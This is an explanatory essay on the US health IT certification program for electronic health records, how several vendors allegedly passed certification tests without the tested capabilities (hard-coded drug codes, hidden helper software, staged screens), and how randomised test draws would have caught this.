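# Why third-party certification of software capabilities gets gamed: the health IT record and its lessons for AI audits

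## What is health IT certification, and why was passing worth so much?

Health IT certification is a United States government program, begun in 2010, in which private organisations test medical record software and certify that it meets federal criteria. It mainly covers electronic health records (EHRs), the software clinicians use to record what they learn about a patient, order drugs and tests, read the results and exchange information with other clinicians. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs the program. Certification is legally voluntary, but in practice vendors had little choice because Congress had tied a great deal of money to it.

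Several vendors later paid large settlements over allegations that their products had passed the tests without having the tested capabilities. One reason a company might take that risk was the payments tied to certification.

### The payments

In 2008 most American hospitals kept at least some of their records on paper. Only 7% documented care fully electronically, according to ONC's *Non-federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026), and about 9% had a "basic EHR", which let staff document patient information, enter orders and view test results. In February 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act as part of the economic stimulus law. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) told doctors in 2010 that the act initially had a budget of about $19 billion, which reports by then put at up to $27 billion.

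The act authorized payments to clinicians and hospitals for the "meaningful use" of certified EHR technology. To qualify, a clinician had to use a certified product and meet a list of objectives in using it. Stage 1, the first version of the rules, had fifteen core objectives plus five that the clinician chose from a menu of ten. Stage 2 raised the core to seventeen and required three more from a menu of six.

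The money came through the country's two big public insurance programs, Medicare (mainly for people over 65) and Medicaid (for people on low incomes). The official *EHR Incentive Payment Timeline* carried the slogan "Go Paperless and Get Paid." A clinician could collect up to $43,720 over five years from Medicare, or up to $63,750 over six years from Medicaid. Those figures come from the *Complaint for Violation of the False Claims Act* that Leighsa Wilson, a former project manager at the EHR vendor Viztek, filed against the company and its certifier. Its charges are allegations, but its opening chapters are a useful guide to the program's rules. The government's early publicity, including an archived page headed *Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, offered $44,000 from Medicare, and only to those who started by 2012.

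Medicaid's terms were looser at first. According to the archived government explainer *EHR Incentives & Certification*, a clinician could qualify for the first-year Medicaid payment by adopting, implementing or upgrading certified technology, without yet demonstrating meaningful use. Having a certified product was therefore most of what a clinician needed to receive that payment.

In 2015, Medicare also began to reduce its fees to clinicians who could not show meaningful use of a certified product. In 2017, it folded the scheme into the broader Merit-based Incentive Payment System, which adjusts a clinician's Medicare fees up or down according to several measures of performance. Clinicians therefore still had a financial reason to own a certified EHR after the bonuses ended.

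### From criterion to certificate

ONC writes the requirements but leaves testing products and issuing certificates to other organisations, which it authorises (ONC, 2024). Suppose a vendor wants a certificate for software that warns a doctor when two prescribed drugs interact badly.

ONC first proposes a certification criterion in a draft regulation, takes public comments and then issues a final rule. It also approves a test method, which Lee Stevens of ONC said consists of a procedure, a set of test data and a software tool, at a hearing recorded in the HIT Policy Committee's *Certification Hearing* (2014). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency, houses most of the tools. The procedure, or test script, sets out each step the vendor will have to take, and ONC gives vendors access to it before the test.

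The vendor then brings the product to a testing laboratory and goes through the script. The laboratory writes a test report, which the vendor takes to a certification body along with an attestation, a signed statement that the product satisfies the criteria. According to Wilson's complaint, the scripts cover only representative aspects of each criterion, and the certification body relies on the vendor's accuracy and good faith for the rest. A script for the drug warning might use a handful of drug pairs, and the certification body would rely on the vendor's attestation for all the other pairs a doctor might prescribe.

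If the certification body is satisfied, it issues a certificate for the capabilities tested and reports the product to ONC, which adds it to the Certified Health IT Product List, a public catalogue that ONC updates at least once a week. A doctor or hospital picks a product from the list, obtains an identification number for it, and submits the number to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid. The doctor also submits another attestation, stating that the practice used certified technology and met the objectives, and CMS then pays. The doctor usually has no way to check the vendor's claims about the software except the certificate.

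The certification body must also check products after certifying them, partly at random and partly in response to complaints. This is called surveillance, and the body can order a vendor to correct any problems it finds.

A NIST program, the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program, accredits the testing laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. Certification bodies need accreditation to a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065, which covers bodies that certify products, processes and services. For years the American National Standards Institute was the only accreditor of certification bodies that ONC recognised, but now they may use any accreditor that has signed the relevant international recognition agreement. Once accredited, a laboratory or certification body applies to ONC for authorisation, which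 lasts three years at a time. These checks assess whether the tester is competent and follows proper procedures. Accreditors do not examine any EHR, and a laboratory can follow its test script correctly even if the script is weak.

Vendors choose and hire the organisations that test and certify their software. Under the temporary program of the first years, one organisation did both jobs, as ONC's archived page *Certification Bodies & Testing Laboratories* describes. The permanent program separated the two roles but let one organisation hold both if it kept a firewall between the two groups of staff. Some organisations still hold both. SLI Compliance's *ONC ACB Certification Program Manual* (2025) describes a company that is accredited for each role and that vendors can hire for both testing and certification.

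### The Editions

ONC issued its criteria in dated sets called Editions, and vendors had to keep up with them for their customers to stay eligible for payment. ONC's *Certification Program Regulations* lists the final rules. The 2011 Edition came out in July 2010 and covered the capabilities that clinicians needed for Stage 1. The 2014 Edition followed in September 2012, with 59 criteria, some of them optional. From 2015, every provider in the payment program had to use technology certified to the 2014 Edition. For 2016 and 2017, providers could choose between that edition and the 2015 Edition, which ONC had finalised in October 2015.

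The 2015 Edition applied beyond the payment program. Fierce Healthcare's *Updated federal HIT certification criteria highlights data sharing, broader applicability* reported that 19 of the edition's 60 criteria were new, 25 were revised and 16 were unchanged, and that several of the new ones served settings such as long-term care and behavioural health. ONC has since dropped the year from its list of criteria and now amends the list through individual rules. Vaidya (2026) reported in October, in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, that the latest rule removes 14 criteria and revises seven.

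Vendors had only a little over two years after the 2014 Edition's final rule to build the new functions, pass the tests and install the software at every customer's site before all providers in the program needed it. At the 2014 hearing, Colin Banas of the Virginia Commonwealth University Health System complained of "code chasing", meaning that hospitals had to load and test new code at a pace that could itself introduce faults.

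### Why an uncertified product could hardly sell

A practice of ten doctors could collect up to $437,200 from Medicare if it bought a certified EHR in time and used it as the rules required. If it bought an uncertified one, it would collect nothing, however good the software was, and Medicare would also cut its fees from 2015. To make up the difference, an uncertified vendor would have had to offer an advantage in price or quality worth more than $40,000 per doctor. In a 2017 note to clients about one vendor's settlement, the law firm Ropes & Gray concluded that an EHR had to be certified to be competitive.

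At the 2014 hearing, Howard Hays of the Indian Health Service said that hospitals and practices check for certification first and only then compare products on function, cost and support. John Berneike of the Utah HealthCare Institute added that certification can replace a proper evaluation at practices without the skills or resources to do one. Those practices were probably also the least able to notice if a certified function was missing.

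Banas told the hearing that most institutions cannot change EHR vendors quickly, easily or inexpensively. Early certification was therefore especially valuable, because a customer won in 2011 or 2012 was likely to stay. A vendor whose product failed the 2014 Edition tests would have put all its existing customers at risk of lower Medicare fees and given them a reason to switch despite the difficulty.

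Most hospitals and office-based physicians now use certified products. By 2012, 91% of hospitals reported having a certified EHR, and by 2024 more than 99% did. For office-based physicians, ONC's *Office-based Physician Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026) puts the 2024 figure at 91%, while CDC's *NEHRS Results and Publications* puts it at 83.6%. Both report that 95% of these physicians have an EHR of some kind, so they differ on how many of those systems count as certified. By ONC's figures, only about 4% of office-based physicians use an uncertified EHR.

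HITECH caused only part of that growth. The share of physicians with some kind of EHR had already doubled from 21% to 42% between 2004 and 2008, before the act existed. But the payments explain why the growth went so overwhelmingly to certified products, which is what mattered to a vendor deciding how hard to try to pass.

### What a certificate does and does not tell a buyer

Certification, audit and attestation are easy to run together. A certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product meets set criteria. An audit is an outside examination of a product or an organisation, and it may or may not end in a certificate. The payment program had audits of its own: Banas said that his health system had gone through them both before and after payment, for Medicare and Medicaid, and what the auditors examined there was the hospital's claim to the money. An attestation is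 a developer's own signed statement that it has met a requirement. (Clinicians sign attestations too, as above, and the international standards use the word in yet another sense, for the certifier's concluding statement.)

An attestation is the easiest of these to produce and the weakest as evidence, since no outsider has checked the claim. An EHR certificate relies on attestation for everything the test script does not cover, so it is weaker evidence than it appears. A buyer looking at the product list cannot easily tell which claims were tested and which were only attested to.

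A test can also become less reliable when so much depends on the result. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. If nobody had cared about the result, a product that passed a test of drug warnings would very likely have had working drug warnings. But because passing was worth tens of thousands of dollars per customer, vendors had reason to focus on passing the test itself. At the 2014 hearing, Chad Jensen of LaTouche Pediatrics, a medical practice, said he thought vendors were concentrating on meeting the criteria and not always on providing a useful product.

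A certificate can mislead a buyer in two ways. First, the product may lack the capability. In the drug example, the certificate would be false because the software would warn about the pairs in the script but give no warning for most others. Second, the product may have the capability, so the certificate is true, but still work badly in a clinic. The patient may still get both drugs because the warning arrives too late or appears on a screen that the doctor rarely opens.

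People inside the program saw both problems early. Hays told the 2014 hearing that "certified software is not the same as quality software" and that a certificate meant only that the developer had got past the test scripts. Karen Bell, who chaired the Certification Commission for Health IT, one of the certifying bodies, was blunter. In HealthExec's *CMIO Summit*, a conference report from the program's first years, she warned that nobody was checking the listed products in real-world use and that many were "vaporware", software that exists mostly in the sales material. Bell gave no count, and her organisation had its own broader criteria to promote, so the remark is better evidence of what insiders suspected than of how many products were empty. She also said that a hospital or practice could buy a certified EHR whose prescribing function did not connect to its decision support module, although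 decision support is mostly about prescribing.

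## How did vendors pass tests with software that could not do the job?

Complaints against the EHR vendors eClinicalWorks, Greenway Health, NextGen Healthcare, Modernizing Medicine and Viztek describe ways to pass the certification test with software that lacked the certified functions. The simplest alleged method was to write the test's answers into the program's code. The most elaborate was to have developers fix the software during a break, while the tester waited.

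All five companies settled, so no court decided whether these accounts are true. The accounts come from cases under the False Claims Act, which lets the government, or a private person acting for it, recover federal money paid on false claims. The prosecutors' complaints deserve more weight than a former employee's because they followed investigations and sometimes quote the companies' own emails. But prosecutors chose which emails to quote, and they filed most of these complaints as part of a settlement, so the companies never had to answer them in court.

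### Memorised answers

eClinicalWorks is a Massachusetts company whose website advertised more than 850,000 users. To meet the 2014 Edition, its software had to use RxNorm when it sent a prescription to a pharmacy. RxNorm is a standard vocabulary that gives each drug, in each form and dose, its own code, so that the doctor's computer and the pharmacy's refer to the same thing. A vendor that implements it properly gives its software access to the full database, and the software can then find the code for whatever the doctor prescribes.

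According to the Justice Department's *United States' Complaint in Intervention*, filed in May 2017, eClinicalWorks staff read the published test script and found that it called for prescriptions of sixteen drugs. Developers then typed the RxNorm codes for only those sixteen drugs into the software. Programmers call this hard-coding, which means writing the expected answers into software instead of building the function that would produce them. The company attested that it had implemented RxNorm, and the tester followed the script and saw sixteen correct codes. On 24 July 2013 the certification body certified the product as a "Complete EHR".

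When a doctor prescribed a drug, the released software sent the pharmacy either a business partner's proprietary code or a National Drug Code, which belongs to a separate system, instead of an RxNorm code. After certification, eClinicalWorks employees acknowledged in internal messages that the product did not send RxNorm codes. In May 2015 the certification body retested the function as part of its surveillance, using the same sixteen drugs, and the software passed again.

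In December 2016, after learning of the federal investigation, the company told the health department that it had not included RxNorm codes in prescriptions before August 2016. This confirms that the product lacked the function for three years while certified for it.

eClinicalWorks told VTDigger, a Vermont news site, that it admitted no wrongdoing and had settled to avoid the uncertainty of litigation. It said it had always tested its software before release to make sure it met the program's requirements, and had dealt with certification issues through the government's own process. None of this answers the specific allegation about the sixteen codes. The Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million to Settle False Claims* also notes that the claims are allegations only.

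The case against Greenway Health, a Florida vendor, is similar. According to a summary of the government's complaint by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, Greenway wanted to be among the first vendors with a 2014 Edition certificate and tried to "shortcut" some functions. It allegedly hard-coded its product, Prime Suite, to pass the published test scripts for RxNorm and for SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary for diagnoses and other clinical terms.

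Prosecutors were not entirely consistent about how much of the standard terminology was missing from Greenway's Prime Suite. The Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $57.25 Million to Settle False Claims* says the product "did not incorporate" the terminology and that the company modified its "test-run software" to hide this. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Vermont's *Electronic Health Records Developer To Pay Second Largest Recovery* says the product did not "fully" incorporate it. The milder version is probably safer, since the law firm's summary of the complaint also uses "fully". Prime Suite may have handled some real codes and failed on others.

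Greenway's chief executive, Richard Atkin, said that the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing and that all the company's products remained certified (Associated Press, 2019). Neither statement contradicts the allegation, which was about how Prime Suite had obtained its certificate years earlier.

### A helper product

The Justice Department's *United States' Complaint in Intervention* (2023) alleges that NextGen Healthcare put the missing functions into a second piece of software that its customers would never receive. The complaint quotes many of the company's internal messages.

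NextGen wanted a 2014 Edition certificate for version 5.8.0.77 of its EHR before its competitors got theirs. The EHR lacked some of the required functions, and building them would have taken time and money. NextGen also sold the Knowledge Based Model (KBM), a collection of templates that worked alongside the EHR. Developers could change a template much faster than the EHR itself, so the company decided to put the missing functions in the templates. But the templates did not draw on central tables of data. Developers pasted pieces of code into hundreds of them, which multiplied the chances of error and made the product very hard to check.

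By February 2013 the KBM was not ready either. Waiting for a working version would have delayed certification by more than two months, which "would impact Sales," according to a message from the time. So NextGen built a temporary KBM with the functions the test required, for use only during the certification test. The tester saw the EHR and the temporary KBM working together. NextGen did not list the KBM on a standard questionnaire that asked for any additional software used in testing.

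NextGen got its certificate in early 2013. That autumn it released the EHR along with a new version of the KBM, 8.3, that had never gone through certification. Practices that installed only the certified EHR could not perform many of the certified functions. Adding the KBM gave them most of the functions in some form, but these were unreliable because the KBM often left out SNOMED codes or assigned the wrong ones. NextGen still told customers that the EHR was complete without the KBM, because admitting otherwise would have revealed what had happened in the test.

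The rules allowed an EHR to rely on outside components if the vendor named them. NextGen's alleged deception was that it concealed the component it used and then never released it. Its leaders reportedly argued that they could use a temporary product because they were submitting only the EHR for certification. But if only the EHR was being certified, it should have been tested by itself, and by the government's account it would have failed.

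Some employees called the plan "smoke & mirrors" at the time, and one wrote that it amounted to "faking the certification." A manager later wrote, "It was always hacked to pass."

Prosecutors could not establish exactly what the temporary KBM had done during the test, because NextGen did not keep it. They alleged only "upon information and belief" that it could perform nothing beyond the scripted tasks. Lawyers use that phrase for something they believe but cannot prove directly. The Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor NextGen Healthcare Inc. to Pay $31 Million* omits that qualification and describes a product "designed only to perform the certification test scripts." The staff messages make that description plausible, and the charge of concealment does not depend on it. The department adds that there has been no determination of liability.

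Three later versions (5.8.1, 5.8.2 and 5.8.3) received certificates without taking the test. The program let an updated product inherit its predecessor's certificate if the vendor attested that no change had harmed a certified function. NextGen attested to this, although according to the government the functions had been missing from the start.

### Staged screens and live repairs

Viztek, a North Carolina company, mainly sold imaging software to radiology practices. Wilson managed the project for its EHR, EXA, and operated the computer during the test, so her *Complaint for Violation of the False Claims Act* gives an unusually close view of how a vendor might cheat during a test.

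Viztek's developers had expected an easy job because they thought they could adapt Opal, an older product with a 2011 Edition certificate. By Wilson's account, they had added little of the required functionality when testing began on 26 August 2015. Konica Minolta was about to buy Viztek, and completed the purchase on 1 October. Wilson alleged that Viztek's president told her to get the certificate, saying "I don't care if you have to lie, beg, cheat, steal, or kill", and indicated that the company could lose millions of dollars if certification was not complete by February 2016.

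The tester came from InfoGard Laboratories, which was both the testing laboratory and the certification body. Viztek could take the test at its office or by video conference with a shared screen. It chose the video conference, which Wilson said gave it a better opportunity to manipulate the test. The tester could see what Wilson displayed but not the managers in the room with her.

For some steps in the script, the developers had hard-coded the answers. For example, a certified EHR had to record a patient's preferred language using any code in an international standard, but the test covered only a small sample of languages that vendors knew in advance. Wilson alleged that the developers made the software work for only those languages.

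For other steps they prepared a fake screen. A doctor reconciling a patient's medicines needs to compare lists from different sources, such as the practice and a hospital, and a certified EHR had to show at least two of them in a single view. EXA could not do this. The developers made a screen by hand that appeared to show both lists and loaded it in a separate browser tab before the test. Wilson ran the script in one tab and, on another project manager's instructions, switched to the prepared tab to show the result.

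If a step failed anyway, which Wilson said happened regularly, the managers told her to ask for a break and pause the shared screen. Viztek kept one and sometimes two development teams on call for these breaks. The teams split up to look for a workaround in several builds of the EHR at once, running on different servers. When the test resumed, Wilson used the first build that worked. After one break, the tester noticed that the version number on the screen had changed but still marked that part of the test as passed.

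Some tests required the software to produce a file. A certified EHR had to let patients view their health data online, download it and send it to someone else, with the data in XML, a structured text format that other programs can read. The tester inspected the XML. Wilson pretended to produce the file in EXA, but the developers supplied XML they had written by hand.

At least once, the developers copied the code from a competitor's sample on an ONC testing website and left the competitor's name in it. Wilson reported this to her boss, who told her to carry on.

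Wilson said that while improvising ways to get around the test, the developers also accidentally made the software display real patients' data close to ten times. Viztek's servers held that medical data because customers were already using other EXA products.

Wilson documented fourteen criteria that EXA could not meet, including calculating a patient's body mass index, receiving laboratory results electronically and reliably recording how severe a drug allergy was.

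InfoGard certified the product on 16 March 2016. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* with Viztek and Konica Minolta confirms this date. One paragraph of Wilson's complaint gives the year as 2014, but that is a misprint because testing had not begun by then.

The government contends only that Viztek hard-coded EXA during the test period and falsely told the certification body that the product met the criteria. It does not mention switched tabs, repairs during breaks or competing builds, so Wilson is the only source for those details. She was present for all of the testing, and her account is more credible because it implicates her as well as her managers. But she stood to receive a share of any money the government recovered. In the agreement, the companies do not admit liability, and the government does not concede that its claims were unfounded.

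### A later version with an earlier label

Amanda Long, a former vice president of product management at Modernizing Medicine, told a similar story about that company's EHR, the Electronic Medical Assistant (EMA). Her *First Amended Complaint for Violation of Federal False Claims Act* (2021) alleges that the company chose remote testing, hard-coded answers, switched between tabs and paused the screen so that employees could change what the tester saw.

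Long also said the company downloaded a future version of EMA, relabeled it to look like the version under test, and showed it to the tester. Presumably the later version could do things the current one could not. If so, the functions may have been real but were not yet in the product customers had.

Long did not see the original test. Her account comes from the company's director of government compliance, who led the test for the company in early 2014 and later reported to her. But Long also quoted an email that another employee wrote in January 2015, while the company was preparing for a surveillance test of version 4.3. The employee objected to having to use version 4.5 and relabel it as 4.3. If the quotation is accurate, the email is better evidence than the rest of her account, because someone directly involved wrote it at the time.

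Other parts of her case are weaker. As evidence that the company had hard-coded RxNorm codes, Long cited an entry made in its development records before the same surveillance test: "Entered required medications and allergies for audit." That might equally describe setting up test patients, which any vendor would have to do.

Long's account also supports Wilson's less than it might seem to. The law firm Phillips & Cohen represented both women, and their complaints describe the choice of remote testing, the tabs and the hard-coding in nearly the same words. The two companies may well have used the same tricks, but some of the similarity probably comes from how the firm drafted the complaints.

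The government did not repeat Long's allegations about the test. The Justice Department's *United States' Complaint in Intervention* (2022) against Modernizing Medicine is mostly about kickbacks, and describes three schemes:

- The company allegedly conspired with a pathology laboratory, Miraca Life Sciences, which "donated" the EHR to medical practices in order to win their laboratory orders.
- It then allegedly took payments from Miraca for steering customers there. Miraca paid $1.50 for each specimen from a practice that sent it a fifth or less of its orders, and $3.10 if the practice sent it 95% or more.
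- It allegedly paid customers and a well-known billing expert to recommend the EHR.

On certification, the government alleged only that between April 2014 and July 2017 EMA "did not always enable" users to work with required vocabularies such as RxNorm and SNOMED CT, and that customers reported inaccurate information to the payment program as a result. That could describe a faulty product that had been tested honestly. The government never adopted the whistleblower's allegation of relabelling. Prosecutors may have doubted Long's account of the test, or they may not have needed it to settle.

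### Five methods

The alleged methods fall into five kinds, and a vendor could combine them.

| Method | What the tester saw | What customers received | Alleged against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | Correct results for the published test data | Software that failed on other data or used different codes | eClinicalWorks, Greenway, Viztek, Modernizing Medicine |
| Special test build | A version of the product that passed | A different version | Greenway, Viztek, Modernizing Medicine |
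| Helper product | The product working with undisclosed extra software | The product without that software | NextGen |
| Staged display | A screen or file that staff had prepared by hand | No function that could produce it | Viztek, Modernizing Medicine |
| Live repair | Software that passed after a break | Software without a reliable function | Viztek, Modernizing Medicine |

Greenway appears twice because the Justice Department's phrase "test-run software" suggests that the company altered a separate copy for the test. The entries for Modernizing Medicine are based only on Long's complaint.

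Some methods required more dishonesty than others. A developer could type sixteen codes into a program and tell himself he would add the rest later. Someone who switched to a prepared tab while the tester watched must have known it was a trick.

Several vendors seem to have meant to finish the work after certification. NextGen spent seven or eight months trying to build the functions it had shown the tester. Long quoted an internal page at Modernizing Medicine that planned "implementation shortcuts" for the test, which the company would later replace with proper functions. But finishing was less urgent once they had the certificate. In 2014 a NextGen developer found that the software was putting the wrong information into patient summaries and wondered how it had ever passed. He guessed that someone had hacked it and said it needed to be reviewed after certification, "and it never was."

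### Defects that needed no trick

The government also accused eClinicalWorks of attesting to functions that existed but did not work reliably. It did not allege that the company rigged the test for these. The main ones were:

- **Audit log.** A certified EHR must keep an accurate record of what each user does. In 2009 eClinicalWorks acknowledged that its log showed staff creating imaging orders that they had only modified. The log also failed to track some deleted orders consistently, and in 2013 it was leaving out the names of imaging orders.
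- **Imaging orders.** An order for a scan that the doctor had not linked to an assessment could fail to appear on screens that staff might use to follow it up. In some situations a deleted order still appeared as current.
- **Drug interaction checks.** If a doctor customised a drug, for instance by changing its strength, the software could strip out the code that the check depended on, and the check would not run.
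- **Data export.** A practice had to be able to export summaries for all its patients in one action, for example to move to another vendor. eClinicalWorks did not allow this. One employee wrote that he did not think the company wanted "to make it easy to extract tons of patient data."

The certification body did catch the last of these in spring 2015, when it found that the software did not comply with the export requirement. Around the same time, the software passed its second test on the sixteen drug codes.

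An honest test could easily have missed some of these faults. The interaction check, for example, may have worked until a doctor customised a drug. The product also kept changing after certification. The government alleged that eClinicalWorks released software without adequate testing and relied too much on customers to find bugs. The company also lacked reliable version control, which tracks changes to code, so a fault it had fixed in one version could return in a later one.

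Software from two of the vendors also allegedly miscalculated a measure used for the incentive payments, the share of office visits after which the patient received a written summary. Customers had little reason to question these errors, which were in their favour. eClinicalWorks counted each patient once, however many visits they had made, and an employee admitted in an email that the company had known of the problem "for a long time". Prosecutors alleged that Greenway discovered the error in its 2011 Edition product partway through a year and left it uncorrected so that its customers would still be paid.

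### What the missing functions could mean for a patient

Wrong drug codes posed the most direct danger. A business partner warned eClinicalWorks in 2014 and 2015 that some prescriptions were reaching pharmacies with a code that did not match the written description of the drug. In March 2016 the company told customers that such a mismatch could lead a pharmacy to dispense the wrong drug, strength or form. The Justice Department noted that other vendors' software had also sent inaccurate codes.

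The failed interaction check is more worrying because nobody would see anything wrong. Suppose a doctor lowers the strength of a drug for a frail patient who also takes something that reacts badly with it. The check does not run, and the doctor, who is used to seeing a warning when two drugs conflict, may assume the combination is safe.

Other faults could delay care or mislead the next doctor. If a scan order disappears from the screen where staff look for outstanding orders, the patient may never have the scan. A specialist who receives an incomplete summary may not learn about an allergy. NextGen staff noted that KBM 8.3 was "grossly miscalculat[ing]" body mass index and converting percentiles wrongly for young children, which could lead a doctor to misjudge how a child was growing.

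Modernizing Medicine allegedly mixed up patients' records. Long said a colleague told her that an episode in June 2017 had affected over 4,000 patients at 200 practices. One practice had taken a biopsy and was no longer sure which patient to call with the result.

The whistleblowers described these dangers in stronger terms than the government did. Markowitz and Ringold's *Complaint for Violation of Federal False Claims Act* (2018), which two clinicians in South Carolina's prisons filed against NextGen, alleged that many of its software's flaws created "an acute risk to patient health and safety." The government's complaint against eClinicalWorks mostly describes faults that appeared "in certain scenarios." When Vermont's US attorney, Christina Nolan, announced the Greenway settlement, she spoke of inaccurate prescriptions and of doctors unable to see a patient's full history. The Associated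 Press reported, however, that she could not point to any case of harm. Such harm is hard to trace to software, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody was hurt.

Software could also be useful even if it lacked certified functions. In 2013, the year eClinicalWorks allegedly passed its test with sixteen typed-in codes, one of its Vermont customers, White River Family Practice, won a health IT society's award for using its EHR to improve quality of care and patient safety.

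## Why could a published test be passed without the capability?

A certification criterion usually covers a range of cases, such as every drug with a standard code or every language on a standard list, but a test can include only a few of them. For the 2014 Edition, ONC also published the test cases in advance, so a vendor could pass with software that handled only those cases.

### The prescribing test

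eClinicalWorks allegedly passed the electronic prescribing test with sixteen typed-in codes. The criterion, which ONC reprinted in its *Test Procedure for §170.314(b)(3) Electronic prescribing* (2013), was broad. Certified software had to create electronic prescriptions in a standard message format and identify each drug by its RxNorm code, using another code only if RxNorm had none.

The test was much narrower. ONC supplied sixteen sets of prescription data, and the tester picked at least two. The tester entered each set, had the software produce a prescription message from it, and loaded the message into a NIST tool that checked its format and some of its content. The tester then read the messages to confirm they were complete and accurate.

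A vendor did not know which of the sixteen the tester would pick, but it could type in all of them. It also had plenty of time to do so, because ONC released a draft for public comment in November 2012 and posted the approved procedure in mid-December, seven months before eClinicalWorks got its certificate. Each case also came with a sheet showing a correct message, which ONC described as the "answer" to the scenario's "question".

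A tester who suspected a product had little room to try a drug beyond the sixteen in the test. Testers had to use ONC's data "without exception" unless the product was unusually specialised or a change would make the testing more efficient. Even then, the new data could cover only basic capabilities. The NIST tool was also built around the published data and could report errors if testers used other data. ONC acknowledged that the data did not exercise the "full breadth/depth" of what installed software might have to do.

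The test for recording a patient's preferred language, which Viztek allegedly beat in the same way, had the same gap. ONC told vendors that software had to handle, at a minimum, every language that has both a three-letter code in one international standard and a two-letter code in another, which comes to more than 180 languages. The patients in ONC's *Test Data for §170.314(a)(3) Demographics* (2013) spoke English, Spanish, Japanese or French, or declined to specify. For the next edition, ONC stopped asking for a demonstration. Under its *2015 Edition §170.315(a)(5) Demographics* (2017), developers only had to declare that their software met the criterion.

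### Reasons to publish

ONC had good reasons for publishing its scripts, including consistency. If each laboratory had written its own test, vendors could have shopped around for the easiest one. Mark Shin of InfoGard, the laboratory that later tested Viztek, told the HIT Policy Committee's 2014 hearing that this kind of testing depends on consistency and repeatability.

Vendors also needed to know what to build. Emily Richmond of Practice Fusion, an EHR vendor, said her company had to work through six sources before it could tell, with some confidence, how its software was supposed to function. Sarah Corley of NextGen asked ONC to publish test scripts well in advance and to give vendors eighteen months after everything was final. The government later said that NextGen had already passed its test with a temporary product by the time she asked. Her request was still reasonable, and other vendors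 at the hearing also complained that requirements arrived late.

Publication also lets outsiders catch mistakes. ONC posted the draft procedures in batches and took comments on each batch for two weeks, according to its *Certification Programs & Policy* (2012). In February 2013 it corrected the code for French in the language test to "fra". French has two three-letter codes in the standard, and the earlier version presumably used the other. If the test had been secret, vendors with correct software might have failed it without learning why.

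Legal risk probably mattered too. With so much money at stake, a vendor that failed had a strong motive to sue. A vendor that failed on material it had never seen could have argued that the tester was enforcing a requirement not in the regulation.

These are strong reasons to publish the criterion, the procedure, the message format and some practice data, but much weaker reasons to publish the particular drugs on the test. A vendor that has connected its software to the full RxNorm database does not need to know which drugs will come up. The consistency argument is the hardest to answer, because if testers choose different drugs for different vendors, one vendor may be unlucky. How much that matters depends on the number of drugs in the test.

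### Rigid and clinically odd

Developers and hospital technology chiefs complained that the test scripts often had little to do with medicine. John Halamka, chief information officer at Harvard Medical School, described in MedCity News how Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center certified its own software in January 2011. Staff followed more than 500 pages of scripts and guides in an eight-hour demonstration. One script required them to order Darvocet, a painkiller that regulators had already taken off the market. Another required them to report an infection the patient did not have.

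Halamka wanted to show the testers real transmissions to the state and city health departments. These did not count because the test script required him to display the encryption as it happened, which a working system hides, so the hospital had to demonstrate a special test set-up. He called many of the other scripts "very well written" and praised NIST for producing them so quickly, but he thought NIST should have tried them in real clinics first.

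He criticized the 2014 Edition more broadly in *Rethinking Certification* (2013), a post on his blog Geekdoctor, writing that the scripts were too prescriptive and covered options no clinician would use. Massachusetts wanted to certify its health information exchange, a network that passes records between providers. The script for sending a patient summary also required the product to create one, which is an EHR's job, so the state would have had to build a "mini-EHR" just to take the test. At the 2014 hearing, Sasha TerMaat of Epic, a large EHR vendor, gave a similar example: vendors had to build and test a quality-reporting file for hospitals that CMS would not accept from them.

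Scripts like these make it harder to distinguish preparing for a test from rigging it. A hospital that did not stock Darvocet presumably had to add it to its ordering system just for the test. Halamka advised other hospitals to assign five full-time staff for at least two weeks to study the scripts, work out the best way to show each function and rehearse. That is honest preparation, but it puts a lot of work into the demonstration itself. A developer who has already built several things only for the test may find it easier to build one more function that way.

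Halamka told the hearing that certification should test a few things in depth, such as the exchange of data between systems, and stop trying to test every variation. Amit Trivedi of ICSA Labs, another testing laboratory, wanted more automated tools that could run more test cases. He also wanted "negative testing", which means giving software wrong or unexpected input to see how it responds. The two proposals are compatible, because testers who check fewer functions have time to try more cases of each.

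### What a random draw would have caught

Suppose a drug vocabulary has 10,000 codes and a vendor has typed only sixteen of them into its software. The software will pass a fixed test on those sixteen every time. If the tester instead draws one code at random from the whole vocabulary, the software's chance of passing is 16 in 10,000, or 0.16%. With two draws, the minimum in ONC's procedure, the chance falls to about one in 400,000.

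This would work even if the vocabulary were public, because a vendor that entered all 10,000 codes to be sure of passing would have more or less built the function.

Smaller gaps are harder to find. Software that handles a share *c* of the codes passes all *n* random draws with probability *c*ⁿ. A product that covers 90% of codes has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of passing 20 draws.

| Share of codes the product handles | Passes 2 draws | Passes 20 draws | Passes 299 draws |
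|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% (16 of 10,000) | 0.0003% | practically never | practically never |
| 50% | 25% | 0.0001% | practically never |
| 90% | 81% | 12% | practically never |
| 99% | 98% | 82% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 98% | 74% |

The last column has 299 draws because 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 5%, so it is the number needed to rule out coverage of 99% or less with 95% confidence. At two minutes per prescription, a tester working by hand would need about ten hours, longer than Halamka's whole demonstration, so Trivedi's automated tools would matter a great deal.

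A test this strict would also fail some good products. Software that handles 99.9% of codes would fail it about a quarter of the time by chance. The consistency argument therefore has some force against a long test that allows no failures, but very little against a short one. A 20-draw test would fail the same product only 2% of the time, and it would almost always catch a vendor that had typed in just sixteen codes. Even a short random test would have been enough to stop the hard-coding that prosecutors alleged.

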